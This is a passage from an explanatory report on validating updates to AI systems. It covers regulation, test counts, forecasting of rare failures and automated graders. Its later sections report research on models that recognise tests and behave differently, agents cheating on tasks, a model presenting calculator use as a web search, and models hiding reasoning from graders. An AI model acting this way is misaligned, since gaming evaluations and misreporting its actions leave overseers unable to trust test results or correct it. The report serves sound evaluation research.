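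The result also depends on which requests are in the test. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 requests concern overdoses and account for 40 of the 60 changes. Drift is then 20% for overdose requests and about 1.1% for the rest. If only 1% of customers' requests concern overdoses, drift in actual use is about 1.3%. The 1.3% is the better estimate of how many customers will notice a difference, while the 20% shows that the risk lies in overdose requests. Abbas and colleagues recommend using both a permanent set of regression tests and a fresh set of requests that differ from earlier ones. The number of requests a test needs depends on how rare a fault it must detect, and is calculated in the next section.

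#### What the statistic misses

The statistic records only the type of outcome. If the old chatbot recommended 5 milligrams and the new one recommends 50, the request counts as unchanged because both chatbots answered. The statistic would probably have shown little about the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, because it counts a flattering answer the same as any other. Abbas and colleagues therefore say testers should also score whether answers are correct for the task.

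Finer categories help if the tester knows which differences matter. The pharmacy, for example, could treat "answered with a warning" and "answered without a warning" as separate outcomes. But each extra category needs a person or program to classify the answers reliably, and a fault nobody thought of will have no category.

### When harmless changes combine badly

Approving changes one at a time can miss a fault that appears only when the changes operate together. CERRE gives an invented example of a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest how much anaesthetic to give. System C watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they deteriorate. It uses strict alarm limits for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, to limit false alarms for staff. System D uses System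 C's predictions to help allocate beds.

The vendor of System A retrains it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients, and the update passes its own tests. But the other vendors validated Systems B and C with the old scores, and the same score now describes a different group of patients. If an elderly patient's score falls from high to low risk, System C waits for a larger change in the patient's condition before raising an alarm. System C may perform worse even though it has not been changed, and System D may then give a bed to the wrong person.

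Each vendor could retest its own product and find nothing wrong. The hospital is better placed to find the fault, because it can run patients' past records through all four systems and compare the final decisions before and after the update. But it can do this only if the vendor of System A tells it about the update, which looked like an improvement by itself. CERRE leaves open how the law should divide responsibility in such cases.

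Changes within one product can combine in the same way. Abbas and colleagues note that a system short of computing capacity may give the model less information or switch off a component that verifies answers. Suppose one update makes a chatbot's answers longer and another adds a second model to check doses. Each works well alone, but together they overload the servers at busy times, and the system skips the dose check. Testing both updates together when few people are using the system would not reveal this problem.

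Testing every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical, because ten changes make 1,023 possible combinations, including 45 pairs. Users will get only one of these combinations, so the most important test is of the exact set of changes the developer plans to release. If that test fails, the developer can remove changes one at a time to find the cause.

Small losses can also build up over several releases. If a company accepts any update that lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, ten updates that each lower it by half a point will all pass, leaving the system five points less accurate. The drift statistic has the same weakness when it compares only consecutive versions. After ten updates with 3% drift each, anywhere from 0% to 30% of requests could have a different outcome from the original. The company can detect the total change by comparing each candidate with the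 last fully validated version as well as with its immediate predecessor.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The law requires developers to reassess some AI systems after certain updates. The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, including those that rank job applicants and many that are part of medical devices. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets requirements such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

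Under the EU AI Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes its intended purpose. This definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. An organisation that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

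The delay this causes depends on the product. Providers of most listed uses, such as recruitment, can carry out the assessment themselves, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which still shows the wording from before this year's amendments. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, and medical devices follow the procedure in their own legislation. A new assessment also need not repeat every test. CERRE points to the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect.

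The borderline is unclear. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. CERRE describes several harder cases involving a tool that ranks job applicants:

- The employer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- The employer lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist, using a setting the vendor provided.
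- The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer version that predicts much better or worse.

Whether these count depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated. A provider can therefore do more work at the start, by assessing a wide range of possible changes, to have fewer reassessments later. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this. CERRE suggests that the guidelines should list changes that do and do not count, as the EU's guidance on medical software already does.

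#### The dates now in force

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed its high-risk requirements. According to the law firm COBALT, it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for listed uses, such as recruitment |
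| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The duty to reassess a modified high-risk system will therefore have little practical effect before December 2027. The delay gives the standards bodies time to finish the standards for high-risk systems. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

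The ban took effect this week and applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It covers systems intended to produce such images and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce them because the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A company that adds photo editing to a chatbot, or retrains the filter on an existing image tool, now has a legal reason to test whether the system will undress people in photographs, as Grok did.

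The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Developers commonly run A/B tests of new versions, and CERRE finds it unclear when these are exempt. High-risk systems have a regulated route for real-world tests, but CERRE sees no equivalent for general-purpose models.

### General-purpose models in the EU and California

A general-purpose chatbot usually has no initial conformity assessment to compare an update against. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers that sign it write a report on each such model, describing its serious risks and why they consider them acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to believe this justification no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have made the model more capable. If the reason is a deliberate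 change, they must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. They also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Like the list of claims described above, this trigger depends on whether the old argument for safety still holds. It also leaves the first judgement to the developer, so a company that doesn't notice a new ability has no reason to reopen its report.

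The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, so a shorter evaluation does not automatically break the code. The code also requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues, in their own interpretation of the code, suggest matching the access to the size of the update. For a minor update, evaluators might only need to question the model and read its answers. For a large gain in ability, they would also get a limited view of the model's internal workings and substantial information about it. If the abilities had changed fundamentally, or the decision to release depended on the results, they would get full technical access. The Commission had not requested formal standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, and signing the code does not bring the legal presumption of compliance that such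 standards would.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.

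SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The law sets no criteria of its own, so a developer could set the threshold high, but outsiders could at least see the rule and check whether the company followed it. SB 53 requires disclosure but no particular tests, whereas the EU code expects its signatories to complete a new assessment first.

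SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. The definition includes injuries caused by a loss of control over a model and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but probably not an update that made a chatbot flatter its users. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company that takes two months to understand a warning sign may still report on time.

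### Approval before the change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers settle some of these questions before an update exists. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

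One example is a program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on CT scans. It can become less accurate after launch as hospitals buy new scanners and their patients change. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* that the manufacturer can then retrain it on newer scans. The retraining plan has three parts, shown here with invented details.

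| Part of the plan | Purpose | For the embolism program |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | States which changes the manufacturer expects to make | Retraining on scans from new types of scanner |
| Modification protocol | Sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release | Test on every type of scanner; release only if the program finds at least 90% of clots on each |
| Impact assessment | Weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together | Retraining may reduce accuracy on older scanners, so keep older scans for testing |

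Suppose retraining and testing take six weeks and a new FDA review would take another 20. Without a plan, hospitals would use the outdated version for 26 weeks. A plan cuts that to six because the FDA does its review in advance. Validation takes the same time either way, because the manufacturer still has to run every test in the protocol.

The protocol can also stop an update. Suppose the retrained program finds 96% of clots on the new scanners, up from 85%, but its rate on the older ones falls from 91% to 88%. Overall, it has improved for a hospital that uses mostly new scanners, but it fails the 90% rule on the older ones, so the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. González and colleagues explain that a model that continues training only on new cases can lose what it learned from earlier ones. The manufacturer may be unable to retrain it on everything because privacy rules required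 it to delete older scans.

#### What a plan can't cover

A plan covers only the changes its authors foresaw. Extending the program to look for lung cancer as well would be a new intended use, so the manufacturer would need an ordinary review. A change that introduced new risks would also need one. González and colleagues consider small extensions acceptable, such as adding a new group of patients, but it takes judgement to decide whether a change is a small extension or a new use.

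The FDA also approves the protocol before anyone has seen the results, so how well the plan protects patients depends on its pass marks. González and colleagues criticise the American and European rules for leaving important choices to manufacturers and regulators. These include which measures to use, how large a decline matters, and what to do when a new version is better for some patients and worse for others. They want manufacturers to settle these questions before approval. A manufacturer that already has an improved version ready has an interest in choosing answers that favour its release.

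The EU's exemption for planned changes works similarly, and Article 43 extends it to systems that keep learning after release. The provider must have assessed the changes in advance, and CERRE notes that they must stay within the limits the provider set at that time.

### Whether strict triggers discourage useful updates

Critics argue that strict triggers can make patients less safe, because a manufacturer may leave an outdated product in use if every improvement requires an expensive approval. The main evidence is a 2024 analysis by Wu and colleagues, cited by González and colleagues, in which manufacturers reported updating only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices with new data. Europe also had long delays. In July 2023, only seven of the 35 approval bodies tracked by the website Open Regulatory were offering audits within a year.

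These figures are consistent with the objection but do not show that the rules caused the shortage of updates. Many of the products had been on sale for only a few years and may not have needed retraining yet. Some manufacturers no longer had the data, and often nobody was responsible for noticing when a product became less accurate. The 2% figure is also based on what companies reported, so it could miss updates they did not disclose. González and colleagues base their claim about the high cost of approval on a 2010 survey of medical technology companies. The survey was not about AI, and the venture capital association that published it had an interest in the result.

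A better test would compare similar devices with and without change control plans over time. If the devices with plans received more updates and stayed more accurate, that would be good evidence that waiting for approval had been the obstacle. If both groups were still rarely updated, lack of data or money would be a likelier cause. The 2% figure can't show which explanation is right, because Wu and colleagues published it in the same year that the FDA finalised its guidance.

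Weakening the triggers would also be risky, because the original approvals often rested on limited evidence. In an earlier study of 130 approved devices, Wu and colleagues found that 126 had been tested only in retrospective studies, which use past cases, and that 93 did not report testing at more than one site. An update that performs as well as the old version on the original test may therefore still be unsafe at a hospital unlike the one that supplied the data. Updates to these devices are a chance to collect evidence that should have been available when they were approved.

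The strongest argument against strict triggers is the wait for permission, which advance plans can remove while keeping the tests. The EU's transitional rule also gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged, which such plans may not remove. High-risk systems already on the market when the new requirements begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. A recital in the original Act treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A company with an old recruitment tool could therefore avoid the requirements after December 2027 by leaving its design alone, even if a redesign would make the tool fairer.

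## How many tests are enough to clear an update

The number of tests a developer needs to recheck an earlier claim depends mainly on how rare a fault the tests must rule out. About 300 tests without a failure can rule out a fault that affects 1 in 100 conversations, but it takes about 30,000 to rule out one that affects 1 in 10,000.

### When no test fails

If a fault occurs in a fraction p of uses, a single test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the failure rate at which a clean run would be surprising, which by convention means a 5% chance:

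(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n independent tests show no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Kaur (2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in 1983.

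| Failure rate to exclude | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

A 95% bound means that a version with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass all 29,956 tests only 5% of the time, not that the update has a 95% chance of being safe. With only 10,000 tests, the same version would pass them all 37% of the time. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 1,000 faulty conversations a day in the earlier example of a chatbot with 10 million daily conversations.

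Public safety tests are much smaller than this. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520. A model that gave a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 such prompts would have a 59% chance of a perfect result on AdvBench. Kaur recommends that developers publish the bound (1 in 174 for 520 clean tests) instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful answers.

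If some tests fail, the tester needs more of them to support the same claim. These are the numbers for excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000:

| Failures found | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

*CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same kind of bound to agents trained by reinforcement learning, notes that the number of tests needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. If the developer repairs the fault, the count starts again from zero.

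The number of tests required also depends on the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certification method for regulators based on Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for many kinds of measurement. The paper acknowledges that the bound is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. If no failures occurred, the inequality would require about 150 million tests to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. That is 5,000 times as many as the rule of three requires.

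#### Needing fewer tests

A developer can reduce the number of tests by proving that part of the system can't fail. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes this for ordinary software. If a proof covers all but a fraction w of uses, the tester needs only w times as many tests, all drawn from that fraction. For example, ordinary code might ensure that a pharmacy's chatbot can place orders only through a tool that 1% of requests reach. Then 300 tests of those requests without a wrong order would be enough to show that wrong orders affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests overall.

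For the rarest faults, Kaur recommends tests that better distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of experts would get dangerous help from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But the team's failure would provide no evidence if it also succeeded against 90% of acceptable models, so the calculation requires both success rates, and developers seldom publish either.

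### Tests must resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that the version stays the same, and that the tester recognises every failure. Most importantly, it assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a chatbot fails only in Portuguese, and 2% of its users write in Portuguese, 30,000 clean tests in English would not detect the fault. The failure rate could be as high as 2%, which is 200 times the upper bound of 0.01% that the rule gives.

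Kaur compared the wording of two public benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real requests, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble deliberate attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

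### Comparing two versions

A developer often wants to know whether an update has made a known fault more common. This usually takes more tests than bounding the fault's rate in one version, because chance affects the results for both the old and new versions.

The number of tests needed depends partly on power, the probability of detecting a real change of a given size. At 80% power, a tester misses such a change one time in five. The tester also has to limit false alarms. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, which looks for both rises and falls, a tester comparing two equally good versions would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time.

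For 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, the approximate number of tests for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.5% takes about 7,700 tests per version.

| Old rate | New rate | Tests per version |
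|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 785,000 |

With only 1,000 tests per version, a tester has about a 17% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5%. This chance is called the test's power. When it is that low, a report of "no significant difference" is almost no evidence that the update is as safe as the previous version. Kaur found the same weakness in eight public benchmarks. None had 80% power to detect a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%, and AdvBench had 23%.

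Giving both versions the same requests can reduce the number needed, because requests that both versions fail on no longer add noise. In the best case, the new version fails on everything the old one failed on, plus another 0.5% of requests, and the tester needs only about 1,600 requests. The reduction is smaller if the update fixes some failures while causing others.

### From tests to days

The time a set of tests takes depends on how long each one lasts and how many can run at once. If each test takes one minute and 20 run at a time, 30,000 tests take 25 hours. If each test is an eight-hour agent task and 100 run at a time, 30,000 take 100 days.

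An evaluator with two weeks of access could complete 4,200 of those agent tasks by running them day and night. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 1,400. Finishing all 30,000 in one week would require running more than 1,400 at once. Automated tools can help, but each copy of the agent needs its own computer, files and accounts, and the tester has to reset them after every run.

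An agent's tools also make the tests harder to build. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical agent task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change things outside the conversation. A tester can't safely let an unreleased agent send real emails or delete real files, and may be unable to reconstruct what the email and file systems contained when a user made the original request.

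At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues used another language model to generate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to online services. They then showed a third model pairs of real and simulated runs. It misidentified the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, about chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources.

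A tester can't save time by counting each step of a task as a separate test, because an early mistake affects everything that follows. Each step must also be much more reliable than the task as a whole. If a task has 300 steps and the tester wants it to fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, each step must fail less than about once in 3 million.

For dangerous tasks, the number of attempts also matters. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies how to bound the probability that an agent completes a task within a given number of attempts. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking into a computer on each independent attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

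### Stopping early

Testers can save time by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but they make more errors if they do this without a plan. Suppose a tester runs 30,000 tests, finds one failure, and extends the run to 47,400 in the hope of finding no more. This second chance raises the probability of passing a version with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 5% to about 7.6%. Comparisons between versions have the same problem. A tester who checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant difference gets a false alarm about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

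Sequential testing avoids this by setting a stopping rule in advance that accounts for every look at the results. In the classic method, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, the developer keeps a running score. Suppose the developer would accept a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in 100. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 10, because a failure is ten times as likely at the higher rate, and each clean test multiplies it by about 0.991. The developer rejects the version if the score reaches 20 and passes it if the score falls to 1/20. A version at either rate has at most a 5% chance of getting the wrong verdict, however often the developer checks the results.

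Under this rule, a version passes after 332 tests if none fail, slightly more than the 299 required by a fixed test. After one failure, it needs 586 clean tests in total. Two failures in the first 179 tests are enough to reject it. A version that fails one test in ten has its second failure after 20 tests on average, so the developer learns quickly that it is bad.

Early stopping therefore saves the most time on bad versions. It saves much less on good ones, because ruling out a rare fault still takes a long run of tests without a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses bounds that remain valid however often someone checks the results. It notes that these bounds require somewhat more tests, but that as faults get rarer, the number needed grows in the same way. *CORE-RL* suggests starting with a few tests and adding more only while the version still has a realistic chance of passing.

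#### False alarms from many tests

A large set of tests produces false alarms even when nothing has changed. If a developer compares two equally good versions on 200 independent tests at the 5% level, it should expect about 10 significant differences. About five will look like improvements, and the developer may be tempted to advertise them.

The developer could make each test stricter. A significance level of 0.025% for each of the 200 tests keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% would then take about 20,000 runs per version, up from 7,700. Repeating only the tests that raised an alarm, using new requests, often takes fewer runs. Of 10 false alarms, a second round at the 5% level would on average leave fewer than one. The second round can also miss a real fault, so it needs enough runs to make that unlikely.

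### Forecasting rare failures

Researchers have looked for ways to learn about rare failures without running enough tests to see them. One approach relies on the variation in a language model's answers to the same request. A request that the model refuses in every ordinary test may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. A tester who measures that chance for many requests can learn about failures that did not occur in the tests.

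Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, rank requests by this probability and look at how the highest values grow as the number of requests increases. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Under extreme value theory, the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

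For example, the riskiest of 100 requests might produce a harmful answer one time in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 might do so one time in 10,000. Extending the line gives a rate of about 1 in 470 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. The developer would have reason to expect harmful answers after release, even though an ordinary test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have produced none.

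Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The requests asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, instead of harmful answers in general. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They predicted whether any request would produce a harmful answer more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. No forecast covered a set of requests more than 1,000 times as large as the test set, and both sets contained the same kind of requests.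 *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that such forecasts can fail when real use includes a rare kind of request missing from the test set. It proposes training agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast, and reports little or no loss of safety or performance.

#### Making failures more common

Another approach makes failures more common on purpose, then corrects the estimate to account for this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version. They sample answers from that version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and each was 1,000 times more likely from the unsafe version, the original's estimated failure rate is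 1 in 10,000. A direct test of 500 answers from the original would have found no failures 95% of the time.

On small open models, the method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, which most outside evaluators don't have, and the researchers did not test it on long conversations or on models that reason before answering. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, without making an unsafe version. It repeatedly shifts effort toward the unfinished answers that seem most likely to become harmful, but choosing those answers still requires reading the model's internal activity.

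These methods estimate risk for a chosen set of requests, and the choice can greatly affect the estimate. When Angell and colleagues had a separate model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft's Phi-4 model had an estimated failure rate of about 1 in a million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the riskiest of 25 rewordings.

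#### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues instead take users' conversations with the current version, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new version write the next answer. Automated graders then count how often the answers show each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new version to see how accurately the test rates predicted the real ones.

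One study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models to compare forecast rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the real rates after release. When a rate changed by at least half after release, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts also covered, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

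The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator but present this as a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay and the live system, which they say they have since reduced. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same, partly because many rates barely changed. The method is most useful when an update changes behaviour, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

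Replay can find a fault nobody thought to test for, because the requests come from users. In a retrospective check, the researchers found that replay would have revealed the calculator habit before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of 1 million. Past conversations also can't show how people will use an ability that the old version lacked, such as Grok's image editing.

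Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With it, they correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave more. That is better than chance, but weak evidence for clearing an update.

### Why a clean result can mislead

#### Repeated prompts

A set of thousands of tests may contain far fewer independent ones. Developers often produce a large test set by rewording a smaller number of prompts, and a model that handles one version well tends to handle the others well too. Statisticians estimate how much this reduces the effective number of tests by using the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of rewordings and ρ measures how similar their results are. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A set of 30,000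 prompts then provides about as much information as 8,800 independent ones, and a run with no failures rules out failure rates above about 1 in 2,900, rather than the 1 in 10,000 it would if all the prompts were independent. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating test from the security company Gray Swan that has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. The repeats show how consistently an agent behaves in those scenarios, but little about how it would behave in others. If an agent never cheated, a tester who counted each scenario as one test could conclude only that it would cheat in fewer than about 11% of similar scenarios.

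Repeating a prompt is still worthwhile when the aim is to find failures. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. When they took one answer to each, using the model's most likely wording, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% did so at least once. A thorough test needs both varied requests and repeated attempts, and the report should give the number of requests and the number of attempts at each separately. For example, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful answer from Claude 2, but it had sampled five answers to each prompt. Kaur notes that readers can't work out what share of the answers was harmful, which is the figure that matters to users.

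#### Errors by automated graders

Nobody can read 30,000 answers quickly, so testers usually have another model grade them. If the grader misses one failure in five, a tester needs about 37,500 clean results to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the grader also wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000, it will raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 tests, and a person has to read each one before calling the run clean.

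More tests don't help if the grader always misses a particular kind of failure. A grader that checks only for banned topics will pass any number of flattering answers. Testers can look for such gaps by giving the grader examples that people have already judged, including known failures. The gaps are harder to find when a model deceives its user, because the answer alone may look fine. Williams and colleagues had their graders read the model's reasoning as well, but they warn that future models may reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions.

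#### Models that recognise tests

Models are increasingly able to tell tests from real use, and some behave differently when they recognize a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model can look safer than it is by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities or by acting more cooperatively than it otherwise would.

When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, explained most of its answers. Recognising a test when asked doesn't mean that a model thinks about it while working, but in alignment tests GPT-5.2 reasoned about being judged or overseen in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

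AI models have quickly become better at recognizing tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn) reports a rise in test awareness from 2% to 20.6%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. OpenAI found that reasoning about being tested increased during the reinforcement learning of o3 and later models, even though that training was meant to improve their abilities.

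Telling a model that it is being tested affects some models' behaviour more than others'. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. peralice ran the experiment on one task in a couple of days and calls the findings tentative.

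Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to the results. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other. All six models they studied also behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use, the reverse of what one would expect from models trying to look good. The gap was largest for models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

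An update can therefore look safer or more dangerous than it is when the model recognises that it is being tested, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't correct the error. If a model cheats in 5% of real tasks but never in tests it recognises, 30,000 such tests would wrongly suggest that it almost never cheats. More realistic tests reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, all three of their measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. A developer can also compare test results with behaviour after release, as OpenAI has begun to do, and use the difference to judge how far to trust the same tests on the next update.

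## Ways to finish validation sooner

Speeding up a check shortens validation only if other work is waiting for it. Project planners call the chain of steps that sets the total time the critical path. Suppose a developer settles on a candidate version, then spends three days setting up access for testers, two running automated tests, ten on expert testing, three analysing the results, and five fixing faults and retesting. These steps take 23 days if done one after another.

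The developer could instead set up access early and do most of the expert testing on an earlier checkpoint. Once it settles on a release candidate, it runs the automated tests alongside four days of expert tests that confirm the earlier results. Analysis and repairs follow as before, and the work ends 12 days after the developer settled on the candidate. Both totals are counted from the first candidate, since a repaired version is strictly a new one.

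| Change to the 23-day plan | New total | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Set up access beforehand | 20 days | None |
| Run automated and expert tests side by side | 21 days | None, unless the experts needed the automated results |
| Do most expert testing on an earlier checkpoint | 17 days | Some, if later training changed the behaviour |
| All three changes above | 12 days | Some, for the same reason |
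| Run only a quarter of the automated tests | 21.5 days | The results of the other three quarters |
| Drop expert testing | 13 days | Everything that only the experts would have found |

Dropping expert testing cuts the total to 13 days, almost as much as the three changes together, which cut it to 12. The totals alone don't show that the three changes remove waiting, whereas dropping expert testing removes evidence.

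In the 12-day plan, the automated tests finish two days before the experts do, so speeding up those tests would save no time. Analysis and fixes now take eight of the 12 days, so any large saving has to come from those steps. If the confirming tests contradict the earlier results, the experts need six more days on the final version, for a total of 18. If this happened with one update in four, the average would be 13.5 days. The plan also requires more work from the experts, who would test for 12 days instead of ten if they spent eight days on the earlier checkpoint.

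### Standing test suites

A developer can keep a suite of tests ready, with the accounts, test data and pass marks in place, so nobody has to write tests or argue about what counts as passing when a new version arrives. The FDA's advance plans for medical devices save time in a similar way, by settling the criteria before the update exists.

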